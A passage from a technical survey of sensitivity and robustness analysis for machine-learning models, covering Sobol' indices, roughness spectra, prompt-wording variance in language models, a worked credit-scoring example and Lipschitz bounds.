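The method divides the picture into an 11 by 11 grid, which gives $d = 121$ factors, and assigns each area a mask value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 leaves the area unchanged, 0 turns it black, and values in between darken it partly. The mask values come from a quasi-random sequence, which fills two tables with $N = 32$ rows each. The usual Sobol' design then swaps one column at a time between the tables, and the classifier scores the masked picture for every row. This takes $N(d+2) = 32 \times 123 = 3{,}936$ runs. Jansen's formula gives a total-order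 index for each area, and smoothly enlarging the grid of indices to the size of the picture gives the heat map.

The same runs also provide first-order indices. In one picture of a cat, the eyes had a high first-order index, while the ear tufts mattered only in combination with an eye.

Each index is based on 32 pairs of outputs. Its standard error would be about a quarter of its value if the random masks were independent and the differences were normally distributed. That precision may be enough to rank the areas, but not to state what share of the variance each one explains.

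Fel and colleagues tested Sobol' attribution on networks that were standard at the time. One test was the pointing game, in which an explanation succeeds if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box that people drew around the object. On COCO photographs with the VGG16 network, Sobol' attribution succeeded 54.6 per cent of the time. RISE, an earlier method that also uses random masks, reached 50.8 per cent with 8,000 runs, and always choosing the centre of the picture would have scored 27.8 per cent.

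The deletion test turns pixels grey, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and tracks how fast the classifier's score falls. A faster fall gives a lower value, and lower values are better. The table gives the results for 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Unlike the other methods, integrated gradients needs access to the network's internals.

| Network | Sobol' attribution | RISE | Integrated gradients | Random order |
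|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 0.121 | 0.127 | 0.123 | 0.235 |
| VGG16 | 0.109 | 0.121 | 0.095 | 0.168 |
| EfficientNet | 0.104 | 0.119 | 0.091 | 0.124 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.093 | 0.137 |

Sobol' attribution beat RISE on all four networks with half as many runs. In this test it surpassed methods that use a network's internals on only one network, by 0.002, though Fel and colleagues claim that it can surpass such methods. With 492 runs, or four pairs per area, its score on ResNet50V2 was 0.151, still much better than a random order.

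The results for text show how much the size of the perturbation matters. A word can't be partly darkened, so Fel and colleagues kept each word if its mask value was above 0.5 and removed it otherwise. They applied this to film reviews and tested the explanations by deleting the highest-ranked words. For the BERT language model, the deletion score was 0.662, much worse than the 0.531 for removing one word at a time. The masks removed half the words on average, a much larger change than the test made. Fel and colleagues attributed the poor score to this, because it often took out the words that supported the prediction. When they removed only about one word in twenty, the score improved to 0.527.

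Sobol' attribution explains one prediction and does not search the input space. Every run uses a masked copy of the same picture, so the indices don't show which other pictures the model would get wrong. Repeating the procedure for 1,000 pictures would take 3.9 million runs and produce 1,000 heat maps that the analyst could not usefully average, because the same area shows different things in different pictures. The method also divides by the variance $V$, so a picture whose score barely changes under any mask can have the same heat map as one whose score falls sharply. An analyst who wants to compare pictures should therefore keep $V$.

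Later researchers have used Sobol' indices for other parts of the problem. *Beyond Importance* (2026) applies them to the internal components of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Two studies from 2025 kept the images whole and varied the conditions under which a network receives them.

### Polynomial chaos with brightness, rotation and tilt

Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, studied classifiers for factory inspection, where lighting and camera angle can change. Polynomial chaos is a way of fitting an emulator. It approximates the output by a sum of polynomials in the perturbation settings,

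$$f(\xi) \approx \sum_\alpha c_\alpha \Psi_\alpha(\xi)$$

where the polynomials $\Psi_\alpha$ are uncorrelated with each other under the chosen distribution of $\xi$, so their variances add up. To get the Sobol' index of an interaction between brightness and tilt, for example, the analyst adds up $c_\alpha^2\lVert\Psi_\alpha\rVert^2$ over the terms that contain exactly those two factors and divides by the total for all non-constant terms. No further model runs are needed.

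Bahr and colleagues first applied this to a ResNet18 network that sorts pictures of aluminium welds into six classes. They took one picture and drew 1,000 combinations of brightness (from 0 to 2 times the original), rotation (up to 30 degrees either way) and tilt (up to 20 degrees either way). The output was the log-odds of a class, and they used polynomials up to order four.

| Factor | Alone | Including interactions |
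|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.171 | 0.424 |
| Rotation | 0.110 | 0.297 |
| Tilt | 0.370 | 0.689 |

The second column adds up the interactions that Bahr and colleagues report, which together account for 35 per cent of the variance. Testing each perturbation separately would therefore miss about a third of the variation. The largest interaction, between brightness and tilt, was 0.162. (Their text gives 0.03 for both brightness and rotation alone, but their table gives that value for the interaction between the two, and only the table's values add up to 1.)

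The second classifier checks brand emblems in BMW's car plants. For this test, Bahr and colleagues took 100 photographs of an emblem at different angles and light levels instead of editing pictures. Brightness alone had an index of 0.229, rotation alone 0.368, and their interaction 0.403. Real photographs avoid editing artefacts, but 100 is a small number for fitting polynomials of up to fifth and sixth order. The relative error of the fit was 0.23, compared with 0.057 for the welds, so the high interaction may partly reflect a poor fit.

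Even the better fit could miss fragile regions. In the running example, a polynomial of order four would leave just 5.5 per cent of the total variance unexplained, but it would capture only about 2 per cent of the ripple's variance, and $x_2$ would look irrelevant. If the error of 0.057 for the welds is also a share of the variance, that fit could miss a ripple of the same relative size. Polynomial chaos is therefore useful for finding broad effects, but an analyst should search for sharp changes by running the classifier itself. With three factors, rotating the same picture by one more degree at each of the 1,000 settings would take only another 1,000 runs.

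Each analysis also covers a single object, and Bahr and colleagues state that they do not know whether the indices would hold across the data set. The indices depend on the chosen ranges too. The brightness range includes 0, which is a completely black picture that a factory would probably reject before classifying it.

### Sensitivity inside a network, unit by unit

Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, used many pictures and combined more perturbations. They studied AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, all trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. One set of perturbations included erasing a rectangle, shifting the picture, converting it to grey, blurring it and sharpening it. The other included changing the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, mirroring the picture, rotating it by up to 10 degrees and adding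 a small blurred ellipse. Three further factors were the picture's class, whether it came from the training or the validation data, and the order of the perturbations.

Kharyuk and colleagues used the activations of individual units within the network as outputs. ResNet18 had 553,448 of these at the points they measured. Their Sobol' design, which also gives second-order indices, takes $N(2d+2)$ runs. For ResNet18, this came to 2.4 million runs with the first set of perturbations and 2.9 million with the second. Each run gives the activations of all units at once, so analyzing many outputs takes hardly more computation than analyzing one.

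The class of the image explained more of the variance in deeper layers, as expected in a classifier, but some deep units were still sensitive to simple changes such as removing colour. The order of the perturbations had low first-order and high total-order indices, so it mattered mainly in combination with other factors. An analysis with a fixed order, such as blurring before rotating, would miss this effect.

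To check the indices, Kharyuk and colleagues altered the activations in proportion to their sensitivity and measured how the network's accuracy changed. If the indices are right, altering units sensitive to blur should have a distinctive effect on blurred pictures. They found this kind of effect for blur, greyscale, erasing and hue with first-order indices and Shapley values, though not for every network. Total-order indices mostly failed the test, presumably because they include interactions with all other factors.

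They also looked for classes that are especially sensitive to a perturbation. In AlexNet, the output units for "screen", "television" and "monitor" had the highest first-order indices for erasing a rectangle. This is plausible, because an erased rectangle looks like a dark screen. But the indices were only 0.04 to 0.06, and many other pairings of class and perturbation are harder to explain.

Separate accuracy tests gave a simpler measure of the damage:

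| Perturbation, applied alone | AlexNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 69.7% |
| Mirror image | 56.2% | 69.6% |
| Rotation | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Erased rectangle | 39.7% | 57.1% |
| Greyscale | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| Hue | 33.9% | 55.3% |

A high index for a unit shows where in the network a perturbation has an effect, which may help in repairing the network, but it does not show which pictures are fragile. To investigate that, the analyst can divide the input space by class and average the squared change in log-odds within each class. This would show, for example, whether a small change in hue affects birds more than furniture.

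### Roughness spectra

The Sobol' indices in both studies average over the whole range of each perturbation. Kim and Kratsios (2026), in *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum*, measured the response separately at each size of change. They start at a point $z$, which can be a picture or the network's own weights, and take a step $h$ of length close to $r$ in a random direction. The roughness amplitude is

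$$A(r) = \Bigl(\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\Delta_h^m g(z)\bigr|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

where $g$ is the output and $\Delta_h^m$ is a first or second difference:

$$\Delta_h^1 g(z) = g(z+h)-g(z), \qquad \Delta_h^2 g(z) = g(z+2h)-2g(z+h)+g(z)$$

Computing $A(r)$ for a series of lengths, each half the previous one, gives the roughness spectrum. With first differences and $p = 2$, half of $A(r)^2$ is the local roughness averaged over all starting points and directions. The spectrum is then a variogram, except that the steps go in random directions through the whole space instead of along one factor. (Kim and Kratsios also vary each length slightly at random, so each value covers a narrow band of lags.)

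For image classifiers, they used second differences, which are zero on a straight slope, however steep. In the running example, $x_1$ would have an amplitude of zero at every lag, while the ripple would have 0.027 at a lag of 0.01 and 0.283 at 0.05. A model with a steep, steady slope would therefore seem perfectly smooth, although small input errors would change its output a lot. A search for fragile regions should also use first differences.

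Kim and Kratsios compared networks trained in six ways on CIFAR-10. The output was the margin, defined as the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. At the longest steps, the networks' amplitudes relative to the average margin differed by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.3. At a step length of 0.25, they differed by a factor of 13 in high-frequency directions, which resemble fine grain, and by 11 in fully random ones. The ranking of the networks also changed with step length, as the ranking of factors does when variograms cross.

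#### Predicting damage at the matching scale

The clearest test of whether the scale matters used quantization, which stores a language model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and slightly changes their values. Quantizing some blocks of a network harms the model more than quantizing others. Kim and Kratsios quantized one block at a time to four bits and measured how much the model's loss rose on a large set of text. They then tried to predict the ranking of the blocks by applying all or part of each block's quantization error and measuring the loss on a smaller set.

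| Share of the error applied | Rank correlation, seven models | Rank correlation, three further models |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 1/2 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 1/4 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 1/8 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 1/16 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

HAWQ-V2, an established method based on the curvature of the loss, had correlations of 0.70 and 0.22. The top row is less impressive than it looks because it measures almost the same thing as the outcome, on different text. The decline below it is more informative. It shows that the response to a small change can be a poor guide to the response to a larger one in the same direction.

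The choice of output mattered even more. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the rise in loss on the larger set had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the rise on the smaller set, but −0.45 with the size of the shift in the model's predicted probabilities. A shift can be large and harmless if it only moves probability between wrong words. Kim and Kratsios found this reversal in their data, so they preregistered predictions for a 12-billion-parameter model, where the correlations were 0.97 and −0.22.

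#### Training for lower roughness

Kim and Kratsios also propose a training method, Roughness Source Control (RSC). It adds a penalty to the loss for the squared second difference of the margin, divided by the squared step length. The steps have lengths 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 and go in fully random or high-frequency directions.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with RSC correctly classified 71.2 per cent of pictures with several kinds of added noise, compared with 63.4 and 62.3 per cent for two other methods of smoothing a network. Accuracy on clean pictures was 95.3 per cent with and without RSC. On CIFAR-100 and with a wider network, RSC improved accuracy over ordinary training by 8.6 to 10.2 points under the same kinds of noise and by 17.5 to 17.9 points under Gaussian noise. It lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 0.6 points.

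With RSC, roughness in high-frequency directions was 0.06 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.18 without it. On CIFAR-100, the two values were 0.13 and 0.48. These reductions suggest that the smoother margin caused the improvement. But in a vision transformer, RSC raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by 8.4 points while the measured roughness stayed at 0.06. The single roughness figure that Kim and Kratsios report, which combines several lengths, therefore does not fully explain the gain.

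The noise tests closely resembled the training penalty. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR picture amounts to a step of length 2.8 in a random direction. If training and testing used the same pixel scale, this falls between two of the penalized lengths. The results are good evidence that training can reduce roughness at a chosen scale, but they don't show that RSC helps against other changes, such as rotation. The spectrum is also an average over pictures, so it can be used to compare networks but not to find the pictures where a network is rough.

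### Splitting the variance over prompts

For language models, the natural perturbations are different ways of asking for the same thing, such as rewording the prompt, changing its format or reordering its examples. These have no numerical scale, but variance-based indices work without one because they don't depend on the order of a factor's values, so an analyst can treat ten wordings as ten values of one factor.

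Several studies have decomposed the variance of model outputs in this way. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) divides it among the prompt, the choice of model and random sampling, and attributes 10 to 34 per cent to variation within a model. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) examines which of two items a model prefers. Prompt wording typically accounted for 1 to 20 per cent of the variance in how often an item won, the pair of items for 3 to 43 per cent, and sampling noise for the rest. These shares depend on the prompts chosen, just as a Sobol' index depends on the range chosen for a factor. Adding a few very odd wordings would raise the prompt's share even if the model did not change.

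Sampling noise can easily be mistaken for sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70 per cent of the time whatever the wording. If the analyst runs each wording once, the answers will vary across wordings with an expected variance of 0.21, all of it noise. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance of correct and incorrect answers between the question and changes to the prompt, so it treats the prompt's share as an upper bound. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures noise with ten random seeds for one prompt, and sensitivity to wording with 30 variants of the prompt at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness.

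Wording affects answers beyond noise. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares five answers to one wording with one answer to each of five wordings. Using five wordings raised the share of questions answered correctly at least once by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the share answered correctly all five times by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Both changes were statistically significant in 11 of 12 settings. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose 20 genes from the same data under two similar prompts. Some models gave highly consistent lists when either prompt was repeated but very different lists for the two prompts. Repeating a prompt is therefore not enough to test whether an answer is stable.

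As of October 2026, no published study appears to have divided the variance among wording, format and example order in a single analysis. Some work covers parts of this. *Order Matters* (2025) separates the effect of reordering a fixed set of examples from that of choosing different ones. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) varies the size and structure of the files that instruct a coding agent, where an instruction appears in them, and whether another instruction conflicts with it. A full design would have needed 120 combinations, so the study tests a selection chosen to estimate four separate effects and three interactions.

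The missing study would not be difficult to run. Five wordings, four formats and six example orders make 120 prompts. Running each prompt five times on each of 200 questions would take 120,000 runs and would give first-order and total-order indices for all three factors, as well as the noise between repeated runs. The questions should be a factor too, because wording may matter for only a few of them.

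The analyst can find those questions by computing the variance across prompts separately for each one. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) does this for a small Llama model on questions about cause and effect, and lists the examples whose predictions vary most between prompt templates. These per-question variances are the nearest equivalent to a map of local roughness for language models.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured how parts of the input combine to produce the output. They found that small changes to a prompt could severely alter these interactions even when the answer stayed the same. In tests of 50 open models, larger models and models with supervised fine-tuning were less sensitive by this measure. Finding fragile inputs depends more on whether the measure predicts which answers will change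 under the next rewording, which is a separate question.

### Distances between texts

A variogram groups pairs of inputs by the distance between them, so using one on text requires a way to measure the distance between texts. Counting changed characters or words is simple but can be misleading. Removing "not" from "Do not take this with alcohol" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a faithful paraphrase might change every word. *LLMbench* (2026) gives an example in which the output overlapped 33 per cent with the original after a full stop was added to the prompt, and 41 per cent after "step by step" was added. Sampling noise could account for a difference of this size, but the example shows that a small edit to the prompt doesn't always produce a small change in the output.

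The usual alternative is an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) describes comparing embeddings as a standard way to compare a model's responses. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) uses embeddings to measure the distance between answers to different versions of a prompt. A variogram would also need a distance between the prompts.

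The choice of distance can change the conclusion. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how much each model's repeated answers vary, once with embeddings and once by how well two answers compress together. The two measures had a correlation of 0.93 across models, but they ranked the two models in opposite orders in 115 of 703 pairwise comparisons (16 per cent).

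No study of variograms over prompts appears to exist either. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* comes close. It reports how often two answers differ in correctness, both for repeated runs of one wording and for different wordings. If a correct answer is scored 1 and an incorrect one 0, the variogram is half the probability that two answers differ in correctness. Repeated runs give its value at lag zero, called the nugget, and paraphrases give one value at an unspecified distance. Without deliberate sampling, repeated runs differed in correctness in 0.2 to 4.9 per cent of cases, so the nugget was between 0.001 and 0.025.

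*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses a Taylor expansion to approximate the change in output from the slope at one prompt. This is the counterpart of a derivative-based measure and is just as unreliable for larger changes to the prompt.

To compute a full variogram, an analyst could write 20 paraphrases of each of 200 questions and record the log-odds of the correct answer for each paraphrase. This takes 4,000 runs if the model provides probabilities, and gives 190 pairs of paraphrases per question, or 38,000 in total. The variogram is the average of half the squared difference in log-odds between paired paraphrases, grouped by embedding distance. All paraphrases of a question must have the same correct answer, or the variogram will include justified changes as well as fragility. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole questions.

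The lag should again come from the application, here from how users rephrase their requests. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) measures the embedding similarity between successive prompts by the same person, which could provide realistic distances. But people often rewrite a prompt because they want a different result, so these distances probably overstate the variation between harmless rewordings. Prompts that different people write for the same task would be a better guide.

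## Assessing the robustness of a deployed model

When a model is already in use, the analyst can take real inputs from the system's log. The analyst can base the lag on the data collectors' rough estimate of how wrong the data can be, and the tolerance on how people act on the output.

Suppose a lender uses a model with ten inputs to predict each applicant's risk of default, and declines anyone whose predicted risk is above 10 per cent. The lender and its figures are invented, but the steps would be the same for a real model.

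### Setting the tolerance and the lags

The analyst works in log-odds, where the cut-off of 10 per cent is −2.2. The lender decides that an error in one input may move a predicted risk from 10 per cent to at most 12 per cent, a change of 0.2 in log-odds, so the tolerance for local roughness is 0.02.

Each input gets its own lag. Applicants round their income to the nearest €1,000, so it can be wrong by up to €500. They report time in their current job in months and can easily be off by a month. The share of their credit-card limit in use comes from a monthly report and typically drifts by 10 percentage points before the next one.

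If an input has a measurement error with a known standard deviation, a lag of one standard deviation shows the typical effect of that error. For normally distributed errors, a lag of two standard deviations covers about 95 per cent of cases. The lag should be longer if the lender wants to know whether the same person would get the same answer twice, because both measurements contain an error and the typical difference between them is $\sqrt{2}$ times the standard deviation.

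### Ten extra calls per prediction

The log already contains the model's prediction for each applicant. To check one prediction, the analyst moves each of the ten inputs by its lag, one at a time, and reruns the model after each change, which takes ten extra calls. For 1,000 logged applicants, that is 10,000 calls, or ten seconds at a millisecond each. Estimating the total-order indices by swapping values between applicants takes another 10,000 calls. The sample should be recent and include records with typing errors, because the model will continue to receive such records.

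To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the inputs are independent and that the log-odds are a sum of separate effects, with a total variance of 1.5. The log-odds change linearly with income and card use. Time in the job has a single effect, a drop of 0.8 in the log-odds at 12 months. About 24 per cent of applicants have been in their job for less than 12 months, and 2 per cent of applicants are at exactly 11 months.

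| Input | Lag (upwards) | Total-order index | Variogram at that lag | Applicants above the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 10 points | 0.54 | 0.045 | 100% |
| Income | €500 | 0.11 | 0.00005 | 0% |
| Time in job | 1 month | 0.08 | 0.0064 | 2% |

Income is the second most important of the three inputs, but rounding it is harmless. Card use is also important, and the model is fragile to changes in it everywhere, so there is no particular fragile region to find. The lender needs fresher credit reports.

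Screening can miss an input like time in the job. It has the lowest total-order index, and its variogram is less than a third of the tolerance, because 98 per cent of applicants are nowhere near the jump. For the other 2 per cent, local roughness is 0.32, sixteen times the tolerance. An analyst should therefore not drop an input just because its variogram is below the tolerance.

A safer rule is that if the average roughness is $\gamma$, the share of inputs with roughness above a tolerance $t$ is at most $\gamma/t$, because roughness is never negative. For income this limit is 0.25 per cent, so the lender can ignore the roughness unless even one applicant in 400 matters. For time in the job it is 32 per cent, so the analyst has to examine the individual values using the mapping methods described earlier. The rule covers only the applicants in the sample.

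Only some fragile predictions change the decision. If the log-odds are roughly normal with a mean of −3, about 8 per cent of applicants are close enough to the cut-off for a 10-point rise in card use to turn an acceptance into a refusal. The ten extra calls also identify these applicants. Moving each input down as well as up takes 20 calls, and also finds the people at 12 months who would look riskier at 11.

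Any rule found this way, such as "fragile at 11 months", still needs to be confirmed on new inputs, and the following month's applicants are a natural choice.

### Comparing roughness with error

A model that gave every applicant a risk of 8 per cent would have no roughness, but it would be useless. The jump at 12 months, however, might be correct. If employers in that country can dismiss staff without giving a reason during their first year, the risk of losing a job, and so of defaulting, could really fall at 12 months. The roughness is the same whether or not the jump is correct, so the analyst has to compare the model with outcomes or with what is known about the subject.

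A jump of 0.8 means that someone with a predicted risk of 10 per cent just after the threshold would have had a predicted risk of about 20 per cent just before it. The lender can compare the default rates of otherwise similar past borrowers on either side of the threshold. With 400 borrowers in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a real gap of ten points from no gap.

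If the gap is real, the remedy is to measure the input more precisely, for example by asking for the date the applicant started the job. Otherwise, the jump is a fault in the model.

### Random noise in every input

The ten calls change one input at a time, but in practice several can be wrong at once. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, add Gaussian noise to all the numeric inputs together. They scale the noise to each input's standard deviation and raise it from 0 to 1 standard deviation in steps of 0.01. At each level they find the mean squared error that the network stays below with 95 per cent probability, then divide it by the error without noise. The robustness curve plots this ratio against the noise level. For classifiers they use the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

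The curve is closely related to a variogram. If $\varepsilon$ is the noise and $y$ the correct answer, then

$$\overline{(y-f(x+\varepsilon))^2} = \overline{(y-f(x))^2} + \overline{(f(x+\varepsilon)-f(x))^2} - 2\,\overline{(y-f(x))(f(x+\varepsilon)-f(x))}$$

where the bar is an average over the data. The middle term on the right is twice the average local roughness for random steps. The last term is close to zero if the model's existing errors are unrelated to the changes that the noise causes. When the curve reaches 2, the noise therefore adds about as much error as the model already had.

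Levene and Harris tested one small network on each of five data sets. The table gives the noise level, in standard deviations, at which the bound on the error doubles when every numeric input is perturbed. It also gives their robustness index, for which higher values are supposed to be better.

| Data set | Error without noise | Noise that doubles the bound | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.106 | More than 1 | 0.28 |
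| Breast cancer | 0.020 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.014 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 12.8 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Deaths from cancer | 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

The index almost reverses the order. It rescales each fitted curve to the same height, so it measures only how early a curve rises relative to its own maximum. The network for cancer deaths ranks as the most robust, although its fitted curve reaches about 94 times the original error at the highest noise level. For a deployed model, the doubling point is much more useful than the index.

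Even the doubling point can make a poor model look better than it is. The breast cancer network's error after doubling would be 0.041, less than half of the heart disease network's error without noise. The heart disease network also had an easier test, because Levene and Harris leave categorical inputs such as sex unchanged, and these made up 19 of its 28 inputs. The two regression data sets have only 31 rows each, and the networks were tested on their training data, which makes the original error too low and the ratio too high.

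A comparison by Levene and Harris helps to decide whether single-input checks are enough. They tested each network with every value perturbed, then with each value having a 25 per cent chance of being perturbed. If the effects of separate inputs added up, perturbing four times as many values should halve the noise that the network can tolerate. The tolerable noise did halve for breast cancer, from 0.61 to 0.30, but it fell to a third for the digits, from 0.46 to 0.15, so adding up the effects of separate pixels would understate the damage. An analyst can test this for any model by making one more call per prediction with all the inputs moved at once.

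The 95 per cent refers to repeated draws of noise for the whole data set, not to 95 per cent of predictions. A network could stay below its bound every time and still fail on the same few inputs. The bound must also be compared with a limit that means something to the user. For classifiers, Levene and Harris recommend the knee of the curve, where it starts to bend upwards. But for breast cancer with all inputs perturbed, the knee is at zero noise, so this limit would allow no error in the data.

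### Average and worst-case changes

Random noise rarely produces the most harmful combination of errors. Consider a linear model with 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01, and a perturbation whose Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is 1. The worst such perturbation raises every input by 0.01. Each change adds 0.0001 to the output, for a total of 1. If the changes are the same size but have random signs, their effects mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by only 0.01, or 1/100 as much.

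For any linear model, this ratio is the square root of the number of inputs. With the lender's ten inputs it is about 3, so an average over random errors is a fair guide to the worst case. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels it would be 388. A classifier can therefore be stable under camera noise and still fail when somebody designs a perturbation of the same length to fool it.

The source of the input changes determines whether the model's average or worst-case response matters. Attackers look for the most harmful direction, while sensor errors and rounding are not chosen to cause harm. Applicants who learn which answers lead to a loan are somewhere in between. An attack algorithm can show that a harmful perturbation exists, but ruling one out requires a proof, because a better algorithm might succeed where the first failed.

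### Local Lipschitz bounds

Many such proofs use a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ that limits how far the output can move per unit of distance:

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for every pair of inputs in some region. The constant is global if the region is the whole input space and local if it is a small ball around one input. It also limits local roughness, since $r(x,h)$ cannot exceed $\tfrac{1}{2}L^2h^2$. No step shorter than $\sqrt{2t}/L$ can therefore exceed a tolerance of $t$.

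In the running example, $x_1 + 0.1\sin(20\pi x_2)$, the smallest valid constant is the steepest slope in any direction, 6.36. With a tolerance of 0.005, every input is safe for steps of up to 0.0157. The guarantee is nearly tight for short steps but looser for longer ones. At a lag of 0.05, it allows a change of 0.32, although the largest possible change is 0.22.

For a classifier, dividing the log-odds distance to the cut-off by $L$ gives a radius within which the decision cannot change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that this certificate needs only one run of the model if $L$ is known, fewer than the lender's ten extra calls. But $L$ is not known for a network trained in the ordinary way. Outputs that jump, such as the final decision or a decision tree's prediction, have no such constant, and neither do the standard attention layers used in most language models.

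The bound also depends on whether the output is measured as log-odds or as a probability. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that the function that turns log-odds into a probability has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4, not 1 as some earlier work had stated. Dividing a bound for the log-odds by four therefore gives a bound for the probability.

#### Exact values for small networks

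Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all networks as they grow. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) shows that computing the exact global constant is intractable even for very simple networks whose output is a convex function of the input, although approximating it to a fixed accuracy is feasible when there are few inputs.

Exact methods can still work on small models. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) covers piecewise linear networks, such as those with ReLU activations (which output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged). The Lipschitz constant is easy to compute within each linear piece. The algorithm repeatedly splits the input region and discards any part whose upper bound is below a value already found elsewhere, until one maximum remains. The running time grows exponentially in the worst case, but the user can stop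 at any point and still have valid upper and lower bounds. Splittgerber suggests using the algorithm on small models of sensitive data, and a ten-input credit network would fit that description.

#### Upper bounds for larger networks

For larger networks, the simplest upper bound is the product of the most that each layer can stretch its input. This is usually far too high, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, get a tighter bound by considering only inputs in the ball. Layer by layer, they calculate the range of values each neuron can receive, and then how steep its activation function can be over that range. In a small ball, many neurons stay on one straight piece of their activation function. Computing time grows linearly with the number of layers.

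On a 30-layer network with random weights, the simple bound was 31 billion, while the slope at the centre of the ball was 0.0015. As the ball shrank, the local bound fell until it was close to that slope. The slope is a lower limit for the true constant, so the local bound was nearly as tight as possible for small balls. But this comparison exaggerates the improvement because the random network is almost flat. On a small trained digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units, the gain was modest, with a guaranteed radius on average 6.14 times as large as with the simple bound.

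Xu and Sivaranjani also compared this classifier, whose training had penalized steep slopes, with an ordinary one of the same design. At every radius, the penalized classifier had lower local bounds on a sample of 20 images and failed less often under attack on the test set. With only two networks, the comparison shows that lower bounds can accompany greater robustness, but not how reliably they do.

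Faster methods give up some of this precision. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), the quickest version of an earlier algorithm by Xu and Sivaranjani takes almost the same time at any network depth, but its bounds are usually looser. Another fast option is to sample slopes near an input. Luo and colleagues describe one such method, CLEVER, which extrapolates from the steepest sampled slopes to the likely maximum. Its estimates are often good, but they are not guarantees. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, change the network itself to tighten the bound, replacing the activations that loosen it most with linear functions and then retraining.

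For most deployed models, sampling at a realistic lag is a sensible first step. A proof is worth attempting if the network is small enough for the bound to be useful and either an attack is likely or a single failure would be very serious.

### Confidence does not imply stability

Measuring a prediction's confidence requires no extra model calls, but high confidence doesn't guarantee stability. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin, an arbitrarily small loss and an arbitrarily high local Lipschitz constant at the same input.

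This proves that such cases exist, but not how common they are in trained models. A high constant also doesn't mean that the decision can change. If a model's log-odds are $5 + 0.1\sin(2000x)$, the slope reaches 200, but the predicted probability stays near 99.3 per cent. Another model's log-odds could drop from 5 to −5 within a distance of 0.01. Both models satisfy the theorem, but only the second is dangerous. Local roughness at a lag of 0.01 distinguishes them easily, since it cannot exceed 0.02 in the first and reaches 50 in the second.

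The lender's model has a milder example. An applicant with 12 months in the job and a predicted risk of 5 per cent looks safely below the cut-off. At 11 months, the same applicant would have a predicted risk of 10.5 per cent and be declined. A rule that sends only borderline scores to a human reviewer would miss this case.

Asante and colleagues use the idea to reduce the computation needed for training. They score each picture by comparing the network's log-odds for it and an altered copy, which may be flipped, shifted or partly erased, and dividing the change by the distance between the two pictures. They then apply adversarial perturbations only to the 20 to 30 per cent of pictures with the highest scores in each training batch. They report that this matches or exceeds the robust accuracy of other methods on four image data sets.

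Their score cannot exceed the local constant if the altered copy lies within the region. A high score therefore shows that the output is steep somewhere in the region, but a low score does not rule this out, because the alteration may not move the input in the steep direction. The "local" region may also have to be large to include the altered copy, since a mirror image, for example, can be far from the original in pixel distance.

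### Checking several retrained models

Lenders retrain their models as new data arrive, so an assessment of this year's model may not hold for the next one. In the pit-lake models described earlier, even a new random seed could change which inputs mattered. The analyst can prepare for this by training several versions now, with different seeds and data samples, and measuring each version's local roughness at the same logged inputs.

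If every version has the jump at 12 months, it probably comes from the data and may be a true threshold. It could also come from something all the versions share, such as the way a form codes short employment. If only one of the five has it, it is more likely an accident of training. Averaging the five models would then shrink the jump from 0.8 to 0.16 and the roughness from 0.32 to 0.013, which is below the tolerance. Averaging would not remove a jump that all five share.

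However, five versions may all lack a fault that the deployed model has, so the deployed model always needs its own check. If a fault appears in 20 per cent of training runs, the chance that new runs all lack it is 33 per cent for five runs and 11 per cent for ten.

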